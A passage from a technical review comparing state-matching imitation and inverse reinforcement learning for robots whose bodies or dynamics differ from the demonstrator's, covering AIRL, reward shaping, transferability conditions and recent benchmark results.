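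The method also needs the demonstrator's goal, either specified in advance or inferred. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers a task reward and a constraint together by treating the demonstrator's overall reward as their sum, so the task does not have to be specified in advance. The aim is to learn a constraint from demonstrations with one object and reuse it with objects that move differently.

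### Can current robots work out the purpose?

People often infer a purpose from a single demonstration. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested whether robots can do this from videos of people. Their benchmark keeps the difference between the human and robot bodies roughly constant and changes the scene in four levels. If a person makes tea with a tea bag, for example, the robot might have

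1. the same objects in the same places,
2. the same objects in different places,
3. loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag, or
4. only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steeping.

The robot isn't told how much has changed. At the first level of change it can copy the motion, but at the fourth it has to achieve the same purpose in a different way. In the real-robot tests, human evaluators judged success by watching the demonstration alongside attempts by two unidentified policies. They didn't know the level either, so they had to decide what a good imitation would look like in each scene.

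The main comparison of the levels used four models. After training on many tasks, each model received ten demonstrations of each new task.

| Success on the real robot | Same scene | Objects moved | Same kind of object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| Average of the other three | 38% | 36% | 33% | 29% |
| Average of all four | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

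The table only partly supports Zhou and colleagues' description of the last level as the decisive barrier. XSkill, which learns skills shared by people and robots, accounts for about two thirds of the final drop in the average. The other models declined gradually from a lower starting point, and one did as well at the fourth level as at the third.

It's also unclear how much the last level tests inference. The models were trained on the same amount of data for every level, so they may have seen the substitute object in use before the test. Mixing powder may also be physically harder than steeping a bag. Because each task had only one substitution per level, other objects could have given different results.

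Performance without any demonstrations by the robot is better evidence of whether it can work out a new task from the video. In simulation, the best success rate among 15 model variants was 13% on new tasks, compared with 81% on tasks from training. On the real robot, XSkill did better, with 29% on new tasks. The failures could come from misunderstanding the task or from being unable to carry it out, but these results are still a poor basis for letting a robot decide on its own that a detour was pointless.

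### In defence of close matching

If nobody knows why the demonstrator chose a path, staying close to it helps because the demonstrator accepted those states, while nobody has approved the alternatives. For example, if the demonstrator walked around a pond, a learner that does the same protects any nesting birds or fragile pipe in it without having to know about them.

SAIL's tests give some evidence that matching states can also keep the learner out of danger. Copying the demonstrator's actions led two altered Ants into dangerous states that state matching avoided. But those states were dangerous to the robot, so the result doesn't show that matching states protects things the demonstrator cared about.

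A state that was acceptable for the demonstrator may be unacceptable for the learner. For example, a footbridge that holds a person may collapse under a 300 kg robot. Whether a state is acceptable can also depend on context. A hand may safely touch a stove before someone switches it on but not afterwards, and matching can't distinguish the two cases if the state doesn't record whether the stove is on. Close matching is therefore most defensible when the learner is about as capable and as vulnerable as the demonstrator, and the state includes everything that made the behaviour acceptable.

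How closely the learner should match the demonstrator's states also depends on the possible harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator was protecting the pond, $C$ the harm from crossing in that case, and $q$ the burden of asking, with $C$ and $q$ measured in steps. If the learner asks first, it walks 12 steps with probability $p$ and swims four steps otherwise.

| Choice | Expected cost | $p=0.1$, $C=50$ | $p=0.1$, $C=200$ |
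|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around | $12$ | 12 | 12 |
| Cross | $4+pC$ | 9 | 24 |
| Ask, then choose | $4+8p+q$ | $4.8+q$ | $4.8+q$ |

Crossing is better than walking around only if $pC$ is less than 8. With a harm of 50, the learner should ask if asking is less of a burden than 4.2 extra steps, and otherwise cross. With a harm of 200, it should ask if asking is less of a burden than 7.2 extra steps, and otherwise walk around. Asking is especially worthwhile if the learner will make the trip many times, because one answer can save eight steps on every later trip. If nobody is available to ask and crossing might do lasting harm, the learner should keep to the demonstrated path.

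## Inferring a reward instead of correcting the imitation

A learner that has the demonstrator's objective doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's states. In the earlier effort example, matching the light cart's motion raised the heavy cart's cost 24% above its minimum. Given the cost formula, $3t+m^2/t^3$, the learner could substitute the heavy cart's mass and compute the slower push that minimizes the cost. It could recompute the push whenever the load changed, without new demonstrations.

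Inferring a reward only works if the inferred reward function is right, and many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. The method has to choose among them at least well enough that the learner behaves sensibly under its own dynamics. State matching avoids this problem because it doesn't infer what the demonstrator wanted.

### Why GAIL's discriminator is not a portable reward

GAIL uses the discriminator's output as the learner's reward, but saving the trained discriminator and reusing it on another body doesn't work. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain why in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Once the learner imitates perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Every policy is equally good under a constant reward, so it gives a new learner no guidance.

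A different form of discriminator keeps some information:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $f$ is a network and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the learner's probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. If $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's, then $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. So $f$ ranks actions by how likely the demonstrator was to choose them, which suits the demonstrator's dynamics but not necessarily the learner's. If the demonstrator nearly always pushed the light cart with force 1, $f$ is highest at force 1, and a learner trained on $f$ will push a heavy cart with force 1 too.

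### How shaping spoils a reward

The underlying problem is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

has the same optimal policy as $r$. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. This is called potential shaping, and no number of demonstrations under one set of dynamics can reveal whether it is present.

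Shaping is harmless as long as it is computed from the actual next state. It causes problems when the method stores the reward as a function of state and action alone. Suppose a closed door has two buttons. In the demonstrator's world, the left button opens the door, which then stays open, and the right button does nothing. The true reward is 1 for every step with the door open. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. At the closed door, the shaped reward is 0.9 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right.

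If the buttons are swapped, the stored reward for pressing left is still 0.9, although the door stays closed. Pressing left forever has a discounted return of $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$. Pressing right opens the door, after which each step gives a reward of $1+0.9-1=0.9$, so the return is only $0.9\times9=8.1$. A learner that optimizes the stored reward will therefore press the wrong button forever.

### AIRL: a state reward and a shaping term

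The method of Fu and colleagues, AIRL, gives the network $f$ a structure that lets it put the shaping in a separate place:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The discriminator has the same form as before but uses this $f$. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL, and the learner practises under the demonstrator's dynamics. The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi$. After training, the experimenter discards $h$ and trains a new policy under the target dynamics with $g$ as its reward.

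In a deterministic world where the true reward depends only on the state, the ideal $f$ is the demonstrator's advantage, $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$. This has the same form as the formula for $f$, so $g$ can recover the reward and $h$ the value, each up to a constant. The constant in $g$ doesn't affect behaviour in runs of fixed length, but if a fall ends the run, a negative constant can make falling attractive.

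Recovery also requires the dynamics to satisfy a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. All states must be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Otherwise, changes to $g$ and $h$ could shift reward between unconnected groups of states without changing $f$.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that AIRL can fail to separate the two terms even when decomposability holds. It proposes the condition $\text{rank}(\mathbf P-I)=|\mathcal S|-1$ instead, where $\mathbf P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states.

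Neither condition is enough when outcomes are random. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the demonstrator wants to be in state 1. In one environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. The two states are linked and the rank condition holds, but the demonstrator's choices don't affect the next state. They therefore provide no information about its reward, and the opposite reward explains them equally well. AIRL's proof fails here because it requires all next states to have equal potential, when only their average potential has to be the same for every action.

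### AIRL on a disabled Ant

Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an Ant with four working legs, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy turned the Ant to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. Its average score over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. In a maze with a moved wall, a reward that depended only on the state also led the learner to the goal by the new route, while rewards that included the action led it towards the blocked route.

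GAIL scored -58.8 on the disabled Ant, but this comparison favours AIRL because the GAIL policy was trained only on the healthy Ant, while AIRL's new policy was trained on the disabled one. A state-matching method would also have trained on the disabled Ant. The test therefore shows that a learned reward can outperform a frozen policy, but not whether it outperforms state matching.

Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the learner's dynamics match the demonstrator's. On the ordinary HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1840 with a reward on states and actions but only 892 with a reward on states alone. On the Ant, the score fell much less, from 1239 to 1089. One likely reason is that a state-only reward can't directly represent a penalty for effort, such as the $m^2/t^3$ in the cart's cost function.

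### The two-state counterexample

Liu and colleagues, who developed the state-matching method SAIL, give an example that AIRL can't solve. There are two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. The demonstrator always moves. If $\phi=g-h$ and $\psi=\gamma h$, AIRL's network is

$$f(s,s')=\phi(s)+\psi(s')$$

To prefer moving from $s_1$, the learner needs $\phi_1+\psi_2>\phi_1+\psi_1$, so $\psi_2>\psi_1$. To prefer moving from $s_2$, it needs $\phi_2+\psi_1>\phi_2+\psi_2$, so $\psi_1>\psi_2$, which contradicts the first condition.

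The algebra is correct, but the example lies outside AIRL's assumptions. If the demonstrator's reward depended only on the state, staying and moving would earn the same immediate reward. Moving from $s_1$ would then be strictly better than staying only if $s_2$ had the higher value, and moving from $s_2$ only if $s_1$ did. These can't both be true, so no state-only reward makes alternation uniquely optimal. A constant reward makes alternation optimal only because it makes every policy optimal. If the demonstrator strictly prefers to alternate, its reward must depend on the movement itself or on something the state doesn't record.

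SAIL's reward for matching the distribution of states would not solve the example on its own either. The alternating demonstrator spends half its time in each state, and so does an agent that tosses a coin at every step. The reward also depends only on the next state, which leads to the same contradiction. SAIL's local part solves the problem because it predicts $s_2$ after $s_1$ and $s_1$ after $s_2$. A discriminator on transitions would work too, since the demonstrator never stays in the same state. AIRL can either let $g$ depend on the action, which loses the guarantee of portability, or add the missing information to the state.

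Liu and colleagues consider Walker and HalfCheetah to be extensions of this two-state graph. The resemblance is limited because these robots' states include velocity, so a reward for moving forwards is a function of the state. Swinging the legs back and forth is simply a good way to earn that reward.

### Inference without the demonstrator's dynamics

AIRL learns its reward by practising under the demonstrator's dynamics, which is impossible if the demonstrator is a person. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* studies a learner that can practise only under its own dynamics. It starts from maximum causal entropy inference, which looks for the most random policy that visits states as often as the demonstrator did:

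$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_\pi(s)=\rho_E(s)$$

The algorithm finds a reward for each state as it solves the problem. It raises the reward for states that the learner visits too rarely and lowers it for states that the learner visits too often.

The paper bounds what the mismatch can cost. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy learned from demonstrations under the learner's own dynamics, and $\pi_2$ the one learned from demonstrations under different dynamics. Their true returns for the learner satisfy

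$$|J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)|\leq\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d_{\text{dyn}}$$

where $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest size of the reward. The distance $d_{\text{dyn}}$ adds up the differences in the probabilities of all next states and takes the worst case over states and actions, so it runs from 0 to 2.

A small example from the paper shows how the loss arises. A demonstrator tries to reach a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, but in 10% of runs it slips and ends up in a bad state, which gives -1 per step. The learner never slips, so it can match the demonstrator's state visits only by choosing the bad state on purpose in 10% of runs. With $\gamma=0.99$, this lowers its return by 19.8. The paper's bound on this loss is 1,980, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. The paper calls the bound tight, but the loss in this example is only 1% of it. The example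 does show that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch.

The paper's remedy is an opponent that takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step, as in the robust version of GAIfO. At $\alpha=0.9$, the opponent chooses the bad state whenever it has control. The mixture of learner and opponent then matches the demonstrator, while the learner always chooses the good state. After training, the learner acts alone and the loss is zero. The right $\alpha$ depends on how often the demonstrator chose the bad state by mistake. If the demonstrator had chosen it deliberately in those 10% of runs, the same $\alpha$ would keep the learner from reproducing a real preference.

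In five kinds of grid world, the standard method got worse as the demonstrator's world became more random than the learner's, while the robust method stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. The robust method was sometimes slightly worse than the standard one when the demonstrator's world had little randomness, which makes sense because an opponent can add disturbances but not remove them. The main plots show the best of four values of $\alpha$, which somewhat favors the robust method. A robust variant of a related method also did better than its standard version in a continuous grid world, over five training runs.

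### What a second set of dynamics reveals

If the same demonstrator performs under several known dynamics, much of the ambiguity can disappear. Take a task with 20 states and 5 actions, so that its reward consists of 100 numbers. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave 20 of these undetermined, because $\Phi$ can take any value in each state. Shaping under other dynamics takes a different form, and only rewards that fit both sets of demonstrations remain. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the two transition matrices and $E$ is the matrix that assigns each state-action pair to its state, the reward is determined up to a constant if

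$$\text{rank}\big([\,E-\gamma P_0,\;E-\gamma P_1\,]\big)=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

This assumes that the demonstrator's policies are known exactly and that the demonstrator chooses actions with a known degree of randomness, so better actions are more likely but not certain.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition is too weak for real recordings. In their second environment, the demonstrator's influence on the next state has size $\beta$, and the condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero. But if $\beta$ is small, the opposite reward still explains both demonstrators almost perfectly, and a finite recording may not be enough to tell the two rewards apart. A learner trained on the opposite reward in an environment where it has real control will tend to leave the state the demonstrators wanted to be in.

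They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$, which measures how differently the two sets of dynamics shape rewards. If both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, then under any new dynamics the learner loses at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the task. At 6 degrees the guaranteed loss is 91 times as large as at 60 degrees. The formula is a better guide to choosing environments than to predicting losses, because its constants can be enormous. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and a common measure of randomness, one factor alone is $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million.

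Their experiments in a windy grid world followed the predicted pattern. Two demonstrators faced winds from different directions, and the inferred reward transferred better when the winds were strong and there were many demonstrations. In a companion result, a reward inferred from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. This could be enough for a robot that is 2% heavier, but it gives little reason to expect transfer to a robot with a different body.

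### Choosing which dynamics to demonstrate under

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration. This suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled person for every recording. The learner first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. It then estimates which one would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, requests a demonstration there, and repeats. After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations, the loss under new dynamics $P$ is at most of the order

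$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations ($d_\star$ and $d_U$ measure how many aspects of the reward there are to learn). The second doesn't. It depends on $g_\perp(P)$, the influence of those aspects that none of the available dynamics could reveal, and on $B$, a limit on the reward's size. Only a wider choice of dynamics can reduce it.

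The tests used random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss (lower is better) over 1,000 new sets of dynamics, multiplied by 100. The ten available dynamics differed from one another by similar amounts in the first results column and by uneven amounts in the second.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference, dynamics chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |
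| Reward inference, each set in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inference, one fixed set | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one fixed set | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Behavioural cloning, one fixed set | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Robust imitation, several sets | 4.9 | 24.5 |

In the first row, the learner chose actively from the start, and a version that began by trying each set of dynamics in turn did slightly worse. With one fixed set of dynamics, cloning the demonstrator worked better than inferring its reward. Optimizing a wrong reward can evidently do more harm than repeating actions that don't quite suit the learner's dynamics. GAIL did very poorly, as one would expect from reusing its discriminator. Most of the benefit in the first column comes from seeing several sets of dynamics, since robust imitation, which learns a single policy from several demonstrators, also did well there.

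In another test, with 100 mazes, a learner that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the remaining squares. A simulated demonstrator does this reliably, but a person might give up. All these worlds were small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones for later work.

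### When only one set of demonstrations exists

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what a learner should do if it can't get more demonstrations. Some methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, though it may be the wrong one. Others optimize for the worst reward that fits, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimize the average loss over the rewards that fit. Because a policy's return is proportional to the reward, this is the same as optimizing a single average reward, and they derive a formula for it.

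The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. They show that even giving equal weight to all rewards between -1 and 1 makes some demonstrated policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Their weighting removes this bias, but it can't supply the missing facts. At the pond, averaging over the possible reasons for the detour still means guessing whether birds nest there.

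The usual procedure estimates the reward first and then plans with it in the target environment, so errors in the estimate carry over directly into the plan. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) solves both stages as one system of equations, which cancels the leading effect of one kind of error in the reward estimate. The method uses two fixed logs of transitions, one from the demonstrator's environment and one from the target. Hao and colleagues report that tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

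Their method needs no practice in the target, but both logs have to cover the situations the new policy will encounter. It also resolves the ambiguity by having the user assume an average reward for each state under some reference policy. If that assumption is wrong, a more accurate estimate won't correct it.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Matching states | Inferring a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The demonstrated states suit the learner | The demonstrator pursued a consistent goal that the method can represent |
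| Information about the demonstrator | Recorded states | Usually actions too, and what else the demonstrator could have done |
| Target practice | Usually retraining for each new body, with the demonstrations | Usually retraining for each new body, with only the reward |
| Typical failure | The learner copies a detour it doesn't need | The learner pursues the wrong goal |
| Main evidence | Altered simulated robots, and real humanoids that follow human motion | Small worlds with known dynamics, a simulated maze and a disabled Ant |

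Inferring a reward doesn't much reduce the practice a single new body needs in the target environment, because the learner still has to find a good policy there. It is more attractive when many bodies share one goal, or when the best behaviour for the learner looks nothing like the demonstration, as may be true of the half-gravity Ant in the AILO tests.

A wrong reward is also harder to notice than failed state matching. When state matching fails, the learner often stays visibly far from the demonstration, but a learner trained on a wrong reward can score highly on it and look fully trained. Someone therefore has to watch the finished policy, ideally under dynamics that were not used to infer the reward.

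There is no good direct comparison of reward inference and state matching on robots. SAIL's tests included AIRL, but AIRL failed even on an unmodified Ant. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with a policy that had not trained in the new body, and the imitation methods in Villin and colleagues' tests had not trained in the new dynamics. For a single robot with one set of demonstrations, state matching is the better-supported choice if the demonstrated states are acceptable. The case for reward inference is much stronger when demonstrations under clearly different dynamics are available.

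### Methods that combine both

Many methods belong partly to both groups. When the learner runs maximum causal entropy inference under its own dynamics, the method is state matching with a reward as a by-product. I2L uses AIRL internally to imitate the learner's own best attempts, and SAIL learns a reward on states to bring the learner back to the demonstration.

A practical way to classify such a method is to freeze its learned reward and use it to train a new policy in another body, without the demonstrations. A policy trained this way on AIRL's $g$ moved the disabled Ant forward. SAIL's state reward would probably fail this test, because it measures how the current learner differs from the demonstrator and gives no signal once the two match.

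A user can also combine the routes deliberately. Lazzati and Metelli's formulation lets the user limit a cost in the target while the learner optimizes the inferred reward. That cost could be the distance from the demonstrated states. The heavy cart could then use its slower push, which takes less effort. A learner with a badly wrong reward would at least stay close to behaviour the demonstrator had accepted.
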